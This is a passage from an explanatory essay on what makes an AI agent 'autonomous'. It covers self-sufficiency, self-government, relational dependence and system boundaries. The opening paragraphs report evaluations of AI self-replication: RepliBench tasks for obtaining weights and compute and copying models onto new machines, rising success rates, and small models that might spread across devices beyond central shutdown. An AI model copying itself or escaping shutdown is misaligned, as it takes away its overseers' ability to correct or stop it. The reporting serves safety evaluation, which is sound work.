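There was little evidence in the first half of 2026 that agents could support themselves. In April, Qu and colleagues found little to show that they could do so over long periods in realistic conditions. They also noted a lack of benchmarks that measure income and costs together, so an agent could score well on paid work while spending more than it earned. *OpenLife* (2026) follows a group of long-running agents. One compiled its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task that the researchers had set.

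Other evaluators test whether an agent could obtain what it needs to keep running without its host. The UK government's AI Security Institute built the RepliBench tests for this purpose. They cover obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping access to those computers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages.

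RepliBench measures separate skills on simplified tasks. To copy itself in the real world, a system would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed. The AI Security Institute judged in the RepliBench report that models at the time were unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

Success rates have continued to rise, with the best rate in a Palisade Research test going from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't access their own weights, so the researchers had these agents set up a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from another company. If Anthropic had then switched Claude off, the copy of Qwen could have kept running, but the Claude agent would have stopped. The agent could start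 an independent system, which is worrying in its own right, but it still depended on Anthropic's servers.

A model that carried its own weights would not have this limitation. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic which suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across ordinary internet-connected devices. Nobody could shut such a system off from a central point. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

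### The objection that nothing is self-sufficient

Even a system that spread in this way would depend on other people's devices and electricity. Every AI agent needs power and hardware, and somebody had to train its model. If all of this counted as outside help, no agent could be autonomous, and the definition would be useless for telling one agent from another. People wouldn't count as autonomous either. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a US Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous but relies on a team for work that one person can't do, while the team relies on the rest of the Navy.

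The driving standard offers a possible solution, because SAE International limits its objection to the word "autonomous" to important functions. This limit appears in its description of the problem, but the next sentence reserves "autonomous" for systems that perform "all of their functions" by themselves. The limit is sensible, but it requires a test of which functions are important.

One possible test is whether the task would fail without the function. This is too broad, because every task fails without electricity.

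A second possibility is to discount anything that is easy to replace, but having replacements doesn't make an agent self-sufficient. This test would discount electricity, which can come from the grid, a generator or a battery, and would still count a model available from only one company. An agent with many suppliers can lose any one of them and keep working, yet may be unable to work without any of them. Similarly, a student who phones an expert during an exam hasn't sat it alone, even if nine other experts could have helped instead.

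It works better to list the functions that make up the task and identify who performs each one. For driving, the standard already lists these functions, which include steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events. A car that needs roadside cameras to watch for other vehicles is therefore not self-sufficient, but a car that needs charging can be, because supplying electricity is not part of driving.

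AI agents do so many kinds of work that no standard list of steps exists, so someone has to write one for each kind of task. For the question about three towns in 1950, the list might include deciding where to look, finding the census tables, reading off three numbers and comparing them. The developers could make their agent appear self-sufficient by leaving out "deciding where to look", which the larger model does, and readers could object only if they could see the list.

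Web search is harder to classify. The standard gives collecting data as an example of an important function, so on a literal reading any agent that needs the web is cooperative. This seems too strict for an agent whose job is to look things up, since the web is arguably part of the surroundings it has to examine, as the road is for a car. But a search engine does some of the looking up when it chooses which pages to show first. A reasonable compromise is to treat the pages as the agent's surroundings and the ranking as a small amount of help.

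The right list also depends on why someone is asking. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can do the accounts doesn't need to know where its electricity comes from. For an evaluator who wants to know whether anyone could stop the agent, power and hardware are among the most important items. The restriction to important functions can therefore be made precise only for a stated task and purpose, and "self-sufficient" means very little without them.

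### The example agent without its adviser

To test whether the example agent is autonomous in this sense, its developers would have to remove the larger model, let the harness continue without it, and rerun the 100 tasks.

If the small model still finished 55, the agent would be close to self-sufficient on the tasks it can do at all. Though it consulted the larger model at every step, it would have needed it for only a few tasks. If the small model finished 5, the agent would be cooperative in the driving standard's sense, and calling it "fully autonomous" would be false under this definition. A result such as 35 is harder to label. No source sets a threshold for how far a score may fall, and reporting which tasks the agent could still do would be more informative than a single word.

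The developers could also remove web search. The small model might remember the populations of three large cities, but probably not those of three small towns, so its score on such questions would fall sharply. If web pages count as part of the agent's surroundings, most of that drop wouldn't count against its self-sufficiency.

Who could stop the agent also depends on where the small model runs. If it runs on the developers' own computers, the company that hosts the larger model can withdraw that model's advice but can't halt the loop. In the case where the small model finishes only 5 tasks alone, though, that company could still end nearly all of the agent's useful work by closing one account, even though no person had ever intervened in a run.

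## Autonomy as self-government

Some writers hold that an AI system is autonomous only if it governs itself. On this view, help from people or machines makes no difference to its autonomy unless the helper also decides what the system is for. Similarly, a town that makes its own rules is self-governing even if it buys all its grain from its neighbours. These writers disagree about what self-government requires. Some say that the system must set or change its own goals, and others say that nobody may hold authority over it.

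### The international standard for AI terms

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has the strictest official wording. It defines a system as autonomous if it can change its goal or intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight". An agent built to answer questions about populations would qualify if it could decide on its own to study rainfall instead.

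ISO/IEC uses a separate word, "automated", for a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. The EU's AI Act uses "autonomy" for something close to this. The Act describes AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, while a note in the ISO/IEC standard refers to varying levels of automation.

The opposite of "autonomous" in the standard is "heteronomous", which describes a system that operates under external intervention, control or oversight. "External" isn't limited to people, so a system under another model's control is heteronomous too. Some systems are neither, such as a program left running on a forgotten server that nobody controls, but which can only do one thing and can't change its goal.

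A system that met the ISO/IEC definition would choose its goal as well as how to reach it, according to *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research. This raises the question of how far a system can have a goal of its "own", and how that goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. bidt also finds that the definition contradicts several others in which people set the goals in advance. Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a predetermined goal independently. In a framework for unmanned vehicles from NIST, the US standards agency, the goals come from human operators or from another system. A larger model could therefore give an agent its goals without making it any less autonomous in NIST's sense, but the agent would probably be heteronomous in ISO/IEC's.

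### Obedience and the self-driving car

The driving standard that recommends "cooperative" for cars that depend on outside help also gives a legal reason against calling them "autonomous". In law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. Obedience is the better reason, because the point about algorithms would rule out all software, including a program that takes orders from nobody.

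Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes a similar idea precise by classifying agents according to whether anyone holds a mandate over them. A mandate is a record of what an agent may do on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal creates the record by an act of authorisation and can revoke it, and what the agent does for the principal originates from it. If Jₜ stands for the mandate in force at time t, and ∅ means that there is none, then:

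- an agent is autonomous when Jₜ = ∅
- an agent is delegated when Jₜ ≠ ∅

The rule covers only systems that already qualify as agents, which must have standing intentions, perceive their situation, weigh how much things matter, choose among permitted actions and revise their behaviour based on results. A thermostat falls short because it only compares the temperature with a setting. The relay, which only passes on a larger model's answers, would almost certainly fall short too, so it can't be autonomous in this sense even if nobody gives it orders.

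A self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The car may need no help driving, but Ferreira treats self-sufficiency as a separate property that both delegated and autonomous agents can have.

On this account, it doesn't matter who chose an agent's goals, because authority over an agent can end while the goal remains. If a woman builds an agent to trade rare stamps and then gives up all authority over how it does so, the agent is autonomous, even though she chose its goal. A foundation may let a research agent generate all its own questions, but the agent is still delegated if the foundation can revoke its permission to work there.

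Ferreira also separates a mandate from ownership. Every agent, including an autonomous one, should have an owner who keeps it running and can shut it down. The stamp trader could therefore have an owner with an off-switch and still be autonomous, provided that the owner had no authority to tell it what to trade. ISO/IEC's wording is stricter, since an owner who watches the agent and can stop it is arguably exercising oversight.

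### Goals from within

An older account gives the origin of goals the central place. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, which may be somebody else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals. Greed is a motivation, for example, and robbing a bank is a goal that it might produce. In the notation of sets:

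- agent: goals ≠ ∅
- autonomous agent: goals ≠ ∅ and motivations ≠ ∅

Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would have no beginning, so some agents must generate their own. In their example, a robot on a car production line normally generates goals of fitting tyres, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

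Somebody presumably gave the robot those motivations. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept this in *Autonomy*, holding that nobody can control this kind of autonomy from outside, but that designers can build in motivations that guide the agent from within. This weakens the regress argument, because the chain of goals now leads back to a designer. Ferreira's account avoids the problem because it leaves out where goals come from. Under that account, the tyre robot is delegated if the factory assigned its job and can revoke it.

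A different approach is to watch what a system does when nobody has asked it for anything. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time and the formation of goals, with separate scores for work that a user has started and for idle periods. To score 4 when idle, a system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test", in which the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does something that stems from its internal state. A timer is allowed if it only supplies computing time, so a program that wakes every hour and acts on whatever its internal state then produces can pass, while one that posts a quotation every hour fails. Level 5 is for systems that set and revise their own goals.

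Three task agents, including Claude Code, averaged 2.29 to 2.43 for work that users had started, but only 0.57 to 1.86 when idle. Everything they did when idle came from schedules. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the Idle-Gap Test, with an idle average of 3.86. Presgraves developed Airi, was the only rater, and scored the other systems mainly from documentation, so the ranking is weak evidence. The distinction between acting within a task and starting one is still useful, because people often use "autonomous" for both.

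For Ferreira, starting work unprompted doesn't make an agent autonomous either. A personal assistant may decide when to act, but it remains delegated as long as its user holds a mandate over it. The table shows how much the results of the four tests can differ.

| Test | A car that goes where its owner tells it | An agent with a fixed goal from its maker, over which nobody has kept authority | An assistant that starts work unasked, under a mandate its user can revoke |
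|---|---|---|---|
| Can change its own goal or domain without outside control | No | No | Probably not |
| Nobody holds a mandate over it | No | Yes | No |
| Generates goals from its own motivations | No | No | Yes, if it has motivations |
| Stays active when every trigger is removed | No | Possibly | Possibly |

### Renting everything and obeying nobody

None of these tests depends directly on what an agent uses. Suppose the stamp trader rents its base model from one company, a larger model from another and web search from a third, and pays for them out of its earnings. Nobody holds a mandate over it, so it is autonomous by Ferreira's definition, although it would stop working without its suppliers. The suppliers' terms of use restrict how the trader may pursue its goal, for example by banning spam, but such a ban isn't a task that the trader performs for a supplier.

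A chess program on a laptop with no internet connection is the reverse case. It is self-sufficient at chess because it needs no outside help to find a move, but it fails all four tests of self-government. Its owner decides when it plays, and its goal is always to win.

Luck and colleagues distinguish a "weak" view, which defines autonomy as independence, from a "strong" view, which defines it as the generation of goals. On the strong view, an agent can depend on others and still be autonomous. A researcher who can't finish a paper alone may fail to persuade a colleague to help, but can still set goals. People also defer to experts in subjects they know little about, and Luck and colleagues think software agents should be able to do the same.

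They go further and allow an agent to choose to submit to another's authority when this serves its interests. On the strong view, such an agent would still be autonomous if it kept its ability to generate goals. Under Ferreira's definition, it would be delegated as soon as the other party held a revocable mandate, even if the agent had agreed freely.

### A supplier that can steer the agent

A supplier can withhold its service, but it can also change what an agent does without giving it an order. For example, the company that hosts the larger model could adjust it to recommend the company's own auction site, and the stamp trader might then move all its sales there.

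Ferreira's definition probably leaves the trader autonomous, since power over the systems an agent runs on is not in itself a mandate. But the answer might depend on how the company changed the model. If it retrained the model, there is no record of an authorisation. If it wrote "send sellers to our site" into the model's standing instructions, it recorded a goal that it can delete at will, and the trader's behaviour follows from that goal. Ferreira counts even a thermostat's setting as a minimal mandate, because a person uses it to give the device a task and can change it. The company could answer that it instructed its own model, not the trader. But the effect on the trader is the same whether the company retrained the model or instructed it, and it would be odd if the trader's self-government depended on which method the company used.

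ISO/IEC's phrase "external intervention, control or oversight" covers steering of either kind. Read broadly, it also covers harmless changes. For example, a company that improves its model's arithmetic changes the behaviour of every agent that consults the model, without governing any of them.

A better question is whether the agent can reject the advice. In Ferreira's framework, text from a source with no authority over the agent is evidence for it to weigh, never a command. A trading agent still governs itself if it compares the auction site's fees with those of rival sites and ignores the recommendation when the fees are too high. If it always complies, it has left the decision to its supplier, whether or not anyone holds a mandate. Testers could distinguish the two cases by giving the agent deliberately bad advice and counting how often it complies.

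Luck and colleagues suggest that future research might find ways of coercing autonomous agents into certain decisions, perhaps through some analogue of drugs or hypnosis. A hypnotised person isn't self-governing, even if the hypnotist has no formal authority over them, and the same should be true of an agent that can't resist its supplier.

### The objection that almost nothing qualifies

Hardly any system that people now call autonomous would count as autonomous on this view. ISO/IEC defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", and an AI agent as an "automated" entity. Ferreira classifies only one of seven illustrative systems as autonomous, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Even that case is doubtful, because if researchers chose the game and the scoring rule and can change both, they are much like someone who sets a thermostat.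 Presgraves assessed six systems, and none reached Level 5 on any dimension.

Defenders of the view can reply that people misuse the word "autonomous", since "automated" and "delegated" already describe these systems accurately. The roboticist Luc Steels made this complaint in 1995, when he argued that most robots were automatic but not autonomous because they were not independent of their designers' control. Luck and d'Inverno cite him in *Autonomy*, a shorter paper with the same main title.

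Self-government can also be a useful category even if almost no agents belong to it. If nobody has authority over an agent, no principal is responsible for what it does, and Ferreira assigns that responsibility to its owner instead. Luck and d'Inverno warn that autonomy in the strong sense could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and add that many problems don't require it. Describing a product as "fully autonomous" in this sense would warn buyers of these risks.

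The reply shows that the word "autonomous" can mislead, but not that everyone who uses it is wrong. A company that uses it to mean "nobody has to step in during the task" is using a sense also found in EU law. The company misleads people only if it lets them think the system sets its own goals or answers to nobody. Luck and d'Inverno themselves accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy, and they think the label matters little as long as the system is robust and flexible enough for its job.

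### The example agent and its developers

The example agent is not autonomous in this sense. Its developers set the 100 tasks and can withdraw them, and the agent has no authority to replace the question about three towns with one of its own. It sets smaller goals along the way, such as finding the census tables, but these serve the developers' task rather than any motivation of its own. It is not designed to start work between tasks.

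The larger model has little effect on this verdict, because the developers would still be in charge if they removed it or replaced it with a human expert. It mainly affects whether the system counts as an agent at all. If the small model adopts every suggestion without evaluating it, the system would probably count under Ferreira's scheme as a "delegated system", like the thermostat, rather than a delegated agent.

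The agent would be autonomous by Ferreira's definition only if the developers gave up their authority over it and the small model did some weighing of its own. Under the other accounts, the agent would also have to generate or change its own goals. It could still consult the larger model at every step.

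## Autonomy as independence from a named party for a named task

The three definitions so far disagree about the example agent partly because they concern different outside parties. The first covers only people, the second any outside helper, and the third whoever directs the agent or holds authority over it. On a fourth view, "autonomous" is incomplete unless we name both a party and a task, just as "immune" is incomplete unless we name a disease. A woman who has had measles is immune to measles but may still catch flu. Similarly, an agent that is autonomous from one party for one task may depend on another party for that task, or on the same party for a different task.

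### Dependence as a relation

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave this view its best-known form. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he called autonomy "a relational concept" and argued that an agent's dependence on others should limit its autonomy. Enoiu and Frasheri, crediting a paper he published in 2000, write that if agent A lacks the means for task T and depends on agent B to get them, then A is not autonomous from B with respect to T.

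*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) adds places for the context and the time. In simplified notation, agent A depends on supplier B for task T, in context c at time t, when A lacks the power to do the task and B has it:

Dep(A, B, T, c, t) when LoPow(A, T, c, t) and Pow(B, T, c, t)

An agent has the "power" to do a task, in the paper's sense, if its chance of success is above some high threshold, and lacks it if its chance is below a second, lower threshold. Between the two, the question is open. The paper doesn't set either number. If the thresholds were 80% and 20%, a small model that answered 5% of census questions on its own would lack the power to answer them, and one that answered 50% would be an unsettled case.

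The formula is harder to apply when several parties contribute. The larger model in the running example can't search the web, so it may not be able to answer the census question alone either. The paper's definition in words handles this better, because it requires only that B own some action, plan or resource that the task needs and A doesn't have. The paper calls it AND-dependence when an agent needs several suppliers together, and OR-dependence when any one of them would do. The example agent may AND-depend on the larger model and a search engine, but it probably OR-depends on search engines, since another could replace the one it uses. In that case no single search company could stop it, so we should name search engines as a group as the party it depends on.

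This kind of dependence is objective, meaning it holds whether or not anyone knows about it. An agent can be wrong about its dependence, and it may rely on a helper for something it could do alone, as the example agent may be doing.

The 2022 definition is loose in that it also counts A as dependent when A's own means are merely "less convenient to use". Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, separate the two cases. An agent is weakly dependent if it could do the task itself but prefers to hand it over, and strongly dependent if it has to hand it over because it lacks the knowledge, expertise or skill. If the small model could finish 55 of the 100 tasks alone, its dependence on the larger model for those 55 would be weak. Most readers told that an agent "depends on" a supplier will assume strong dependence, so it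 is better to use the phrase only in that sense.

Autonomy also depends on what the other party supplies. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish autonomy with respect to actions from autonomy with respect to resources. In their example, an agent needs to translate a word from English to Portuguese and knows another agent that speaks both languages and owns a dictionary. It can ask the other agent to translate the word, or it can borrow the dictionary and translate the word itself. In the first case it depends on the other agent for an action, and in the second only for a resource. They treat these differently because performing an action interrupts the helper's own work, while lending a dictionary does not. The distinction is also useful for judging a capability claim, because an agent that borrows the dictionary still has to be able to translate.

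Sichman and Demazeau also make autonomy relative to a plan. An agent is autonomous in its actions for a goal if it has at least one plan for that goal in which it can perform every action itself. An agent with two plans, one that uses an adviser and one that doesn't, is therefore autonomous even while it follows the plan that uses the adviser.

### Autonomous from the user but not from the provider

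When autonomy is defined relative to a named party, an agent can be autonomous from one party and dependent on another without contradiction. The example agent gets no input from its user during a task, so it is autonomous from the user for answering the census question. If the small model can't work out where to look, the agent needs the larger model, so it isn't autonomous from the company hosting that model for the same question.

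Suppose a man uses an agent to buy train tickets. The agent runs an open-weight model on his own laptop, and its harness stops for his approval before every purchase. For this task, the agent is autonomous from the model's publisher, which can't interfere with a copy he has already downloaded, but it is not autonomous from him.

An agent can become less dependent on one party by depending more on another. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, observe that joining a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also give it powers and resources that increase it. For example, an agent that would otherwise have to ask its user for help at every hard step can ask a larger model instead. This makes it more autonomous from its user but less autonomous from the larger model, so a developer who reports only the first change leaves out the new dependence.

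Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta argue in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (1992) that if one agent depends on another, the second has some power to influence the first. Developers could drop a supplier that steered their agent only if the agent could work without that supplier.

The relation between an agent and its user depends on how much the user leaves to the agent, as well as on means. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore use a second meaning of autonomy alongside independence. They call the party that delegates a task the client and the party that takes it on the contractor. The contractor becomes more autonomous from the client for that task as the client specifies less of it, gives up more of the checking, or leaves more decisions open. In the example, the developers specify only the question, so the agent has what Falcone and Castelfranchi call planning autonomy, which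 means it may choose how to reach a goal that somebody else set. The developers still do the checking, since they score the answers.

The small model then passes most of this freedom to a larger model. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that an agent can delegate searching, planning and choosing as well as practical actions. When the small model queries the larger one for its next step, the small model is the client and the larger model is the contractor, with planning autonomy of its own. The developers have left the planning to the agent as a whole, and another company's model may end up doing most of it.

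### Autonomy with regard to an attribute

In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), the computer scientist Eric Sanchis specifies what an agent is autonomous for, but not whom it is independent from. Sanchis objects to definitions that apply to an agent as a whole, such as one that requires it to control its own actions and internal state. People don't fully control either, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy. Sanchis concludes that such definitions don't divide the agent finely enough.

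His own definition involves no second agent and applies to one attribute at a time. An attribute is a simple, unambiguous property, such as an agent's ability to move between computers or copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose, partly at random, among several ways of using it and can change that choice while running.

Sanchis built a small program to try this out. It travelled around a network of Linux computers, collected the names of the people logged in to each, and emailed the results to its user. It could pick its next computer at random or follow a circular route back to its starting point. A fixed rule proposed one of these options, and a random step then kept the proposal, switched to random movement or ended the program. Sanchis counts the program as autonomous with regard to mobility. It was not autonomous with regard to its two abilities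 to perceive things, because it had only one way of using each.

Under this definition, the example agent isn't autonomous with regard to consulting, because it consults the larger model at every step and has no other policy. An agent that could decide when to ask for advice, and change its mind partway through a task, would come much closer. Both agents might be equally unable to work without the larger model, but the definition doesn't cover that dependence.

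The element of chance is harder to defend. Sanchis includes it to protect the agent from outside command, and adds the fixed rule because chance alone would produce chaos. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they could meet this condition without being designed to. If a developer switched the randomness off, an agent might weigh its options exactly as before but no longer count as autonomous. Abilities can still be judged one at a time without this condition.

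### Writing the dependencies down

Software engineers already have a notation for relations of this kind, a diagram language called iStar. They use it to work out the goals of the people, organisations and machines in a planned system and what they need from one another. Its ancestor, i*, dates from the mid-1990s. The two traditions had some contact, as Castelfranchi cited a 1993 model of dependencies between actors by two computer scientists who later endorsed iStar 2.0.

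The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) defines a dependency by five things: who depends, on whom, for what, why, and how the supplier intends to provide it. For example, a student might depend on a travel agency for a booked trip because she wants to attend a conference. An analyst who doesn't know the why or the how can leave them out. The notation doesn't represent time, so a diagram is best read as showing a single moment.

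An agent can depend on a supplier for a goal, a quality, a task or a resource, and these differ in how much freedom the supplier has. For a goal, the supplier has to bring about a result but may choose how. For a quality, the supplier may also choose how, but the result has to be good enough in some respect, such as a booking being made quickly. For a task, the supplier has to carry out actions in a prescribed way. For a resource, the supplier only has to make something available.

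Yijun Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, uses the i* notation to model AI agents. The user depends on the agent to carry out tasks and find information. The agent depends on model providers for reasoning and on tool providers to act. An operator depends on the agent for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance with rules. Yu calls the agent "autonomous" in the same line that lists what it depends on. This is consistent with the notation, since Dalpiaz and colleagues define every actor as an autonomous entity that pursues its goals in collaboration with others.

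Yu draws these diagrams to find requirements that affect many parts of a program at once. A call to a model provider involves four of these requirements: security, cost, reliability and the ability to observe what the agent is doing. One of Yu's remedies is a "circuit breaker", which stops an agent from wasting money on a provider whose service is failing. An engineer would have reason to add one only after noticing that the agent depends on a provider.

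The table lists the example agent's dependencies in this form, on the assumption that the small model runs on its developers' computers.

| Who depends | On whom | For what | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | The agent | The name of the town with the most residents in 1950 | Goal |
| The agent | The company that hosts the larger model | A decision about the next step | Goal |
| The agent | A search company | A list of pages that match a query | Resource |
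| The agent | Whoever publishes the census online | The population tables | Resource |
| The agent | The developers | Computers that run the small model and the harness | Resource |

The second and third rows have different types, although the two calls look alike in the harness's records. The search company only makes a list available, while the larger model works out what to do and is free to choose how. If the small model weighed the advice against ideas of its own, the advice would be a resource and the second row would belong with the others. The developers would have to know whether it does this to fill in the table.

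The table doesn't show how much the agent depends on each supplier. In iStar, a dependency exists if an actor "cannot or chooses not to" provide the thing itself. This covers both weak and strong dependence, so telling them apart requires an ablation.

### Solvable relative to an oracle

Computing theorists have made relative claims of this kind since 1939, when Turing introduced the oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer.

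The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can do this for every case. Suppose that one could, and call it D. A second program, P, could then take the text of any program and use D to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. P then runs forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, P stops exactly when D outputs "runs forever". D's output for P is therefore wrong, so no such D can exist.

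A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide that problem by copying the question to the oracle and copying the answer to its output. In the usual notation, A ≤ᴛ B means that a machine with an oracle for problem B can solve problem A. If H is the halting problem, this result is H ≤ᴛ H. Any problem is solvable with an oracle for itself, so the result does not show what the machine can do alone. Nobody in the field would report that the machine had solved the halting problem without also mentioning the oracle.

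In other relative results, the machine does a little more itself. Suppose we want to know whether a program will ever print the word "yes". The machine can rewrite the program so that it stops if it prints "yes" and runs forever otherwise, and then ask the oracle whether the new version stops. The oracle does the part that no ordinary machine could do, but the machine has to turn the first question into the second. If D and P may both consult the oracle, the argument above still shows that no machine with this oracle can decide, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it will stop.

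"Solvable relative to" is a weaker claim than "dependent on" in the strong sense, because it means only that a resource was available, not that it was necessary. For example, a machine with a halting oracle can tell whether a number is even, but it doesn't need the oracle for that. The example agent's 60 completed tasks are a result relative to the larger model and the web, regardless of how many of the tasks needed either.

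The comparison has limits, because a mathematician's oracle never errs or changes. The larger model may have caused some of the 40 failures, and its host may replace it next month with a model that gives different advice. A relative claim about an agent therefore has to identify the model's version or the date of the test. Either one fills the time term in Castelfranchi's relation.

### Length, ranking and explanation

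A full description such as "autonomous from its user, but not from the company hosting the larger model, for census questions in December" is too long for ordinary use. People often leave out parts of a relation when the listener can supply them. Parents who call their daughter "financially independent" mean independent of them, and their listeners know it. The short form causes trouble only when readers may fill the gap differently. In a product announcement, one reader may take "autonomous" to mean that no employee has to watch the agent, and another that the agent will keep working if a supplier fails.

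Relative claims also give no single ranking of agents. The agent on the laptop is autonomous from its model's publisher but not from its user, while the example agent may be autonomous from its user but not from its larger model's host. Neither is more autonomous overall. This is inconvenient for a regulator or buyer who wants one number, but there may be no single ranking to find. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, call the use of levels "ambiguous and impractical" because the same robot can be more autonomous in one situation than in another. Mathematicians have accepted something similar since 1954, when Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved that there are pairs of unsolvable problems where being able to solve either one would not make it possible to solve the other.

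Agents can again be ranked by autonomy once everyone agrees on the task and on the party the agent must be independent of. In the five levels named after the user's role, from operator to observer, that party is always the user. Defining autonomy as acting without human intervention makes it independence from all people, while defining it as self-sufficiency makes it independence from every outside helper. Someone who uses either definition has already chosen a party, usually without saying so.

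Self-government is hard to define purely as independence from a named party for a named task, and Pianca and Santucci doubt that independence explains autonomy at all. A simple automatic machine can also run from start to finish without help, and an agent may be able to work independently because it is autonomous, which would make independence a result of autonomy rather than its basis. They agree with Castelfranchi that autonomy is relational, but they base it on robots and people depending on each other, since a robot in a home or hospital has to learn how to behave from the people around it.

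Castelfranchi also treated independence as only part of autonomy. According to *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, lecture slides by the computer scientist Andrea Omicini (2018), Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that real autonomy takes more than executive autonomy, which is achieving a given goal by oneself. It also takes motivational autonomy, which requires goals of one's own. A vending machine can sell a can of lemonade independently of its owner. We learn little about the machine's mind from this, but the owner learns that no one has to stand next to it, and readers of most claims about AI agents want that kind of fact.

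## Whether an external model is part of the system or an outsider

Saying that an agent depends on a larger model assumes that the model is separate from the agent. The example agent's developers could object that the larger model is one of the agent's parts, just as the harness is, and that nobody calls a machine dependent for using its own parts.

This disagreement is about the system boundary, the line between what counts as part of the system and what doesn't. The boundary matters most for self-sufficiency. If the larger model is inside it, the example agent needs little from outside except web pages, but if the model is outside, the agent may be heavily dependent. The boundary hardly affects autonomy in the sense of acting without human intervention, because a person's input counts wherever the boundary is drawn. For self-government, the larger model's suggestions are part of the system's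 own planning if the model is inside, and possibly outside control if it isn't. A claim that an agent is autonomous relative to someone else also needs a boundary, because whom the agent is independent from depends on what belongs to the agent.

### Three places to draw the line

The example agent finished 60 of its 100 tasks. The table shows how that result reads under three possible boundaries.

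| Boundary | What is inside | How the result reads |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | The small model | The small model contributed to 60 finished tasks and has no score of its own |
| The model with its harness | The small model and the software that runs the loop | The agent finished 60 tasks with help from a search engine and another company's model |
| Everything called during the run | The small model, the harness, the search engine and the larger model | The system finished 60 tasks by itself |

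The narrowest boundary suits people who want to compare models, but a base model can't finish a task without a harness.

The middle boundary matches the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. This boundary is less clear than it looks, because the base model often runs on another company's servers, just as the larger model does. Yu's diagrams place the model's provider outside the agent. If a rented model counts as outside the agent, then so do many agents' own base models.

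The widest boundary includes everything the agent calls. Since an agent gets help by calling something, none of that help would count as outside help. The census office's website would be part of the example agent, and so would a human expert who answered its emails. Anyone who wants to include the larger model but not the expert needs a reason other than that the agent calls it.

### Five possible criteria

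One possible reason to count an external model as part of the system is that the developers specified it before the run. This is a good sign that they didn't add it to rescue the agent when it got into trouble, and it lets other people rebuild the system and repeat the test. But developers can specify almost anything in advance, including the email address of an expert the agent can ask for help. A hosted model may also change after they specify it, since its owner can replace the model at the same web address.

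Constant availability is a weaker reason for counting a model as part of the system. The electricity grid may be more dependable than an old laptop's battery, but the battery is part of the laptop and the grid isn't. Similarly, if the larger model answered every request during the 100 tasks, it was reliable during the test but may still be outside the system.

Control by a single party matters more to people who manage agents. Reid and colleagues sort systems of several agents partly by who controls them. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can act on the whole system alone. This is a sensible way to decide who can fix a fault or answer for it, but a poor way to judge capability. If the example agent's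 developers bought the company that hosts the larger model, their agent would count as self-sufficient from the day of the sale, even though it did nothing differently.

A test based on exclusive use would exclude some parts of the system and include some outsiders. Thousands of agents may share one base model, and nobody suggests that sharing makes it external to all of them. An expert hired to answer only one agent's questions would pass the test despite being an outsider.

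The last criterion treats a component as part of the system if it is hard to replace. If only one model in the world were good enough to advise the agent, that model would count as part of the system, even though losing it would do the most damage. The agent would then, perversely, count as self-sufficient because it depended so heavily on a single supplier.

Of the five, being fixed before the run deserves the most weight in a capability claim, because readers want to know what will do the task next time. But it is not enough on its own, because a fixed component can supply the entire answer, as the larger model does for the relay that only passes questions to it.

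### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about people in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Their invented character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook, while most people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, so the notebook is part of his memory.

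They give four conditions that the notebook meets:

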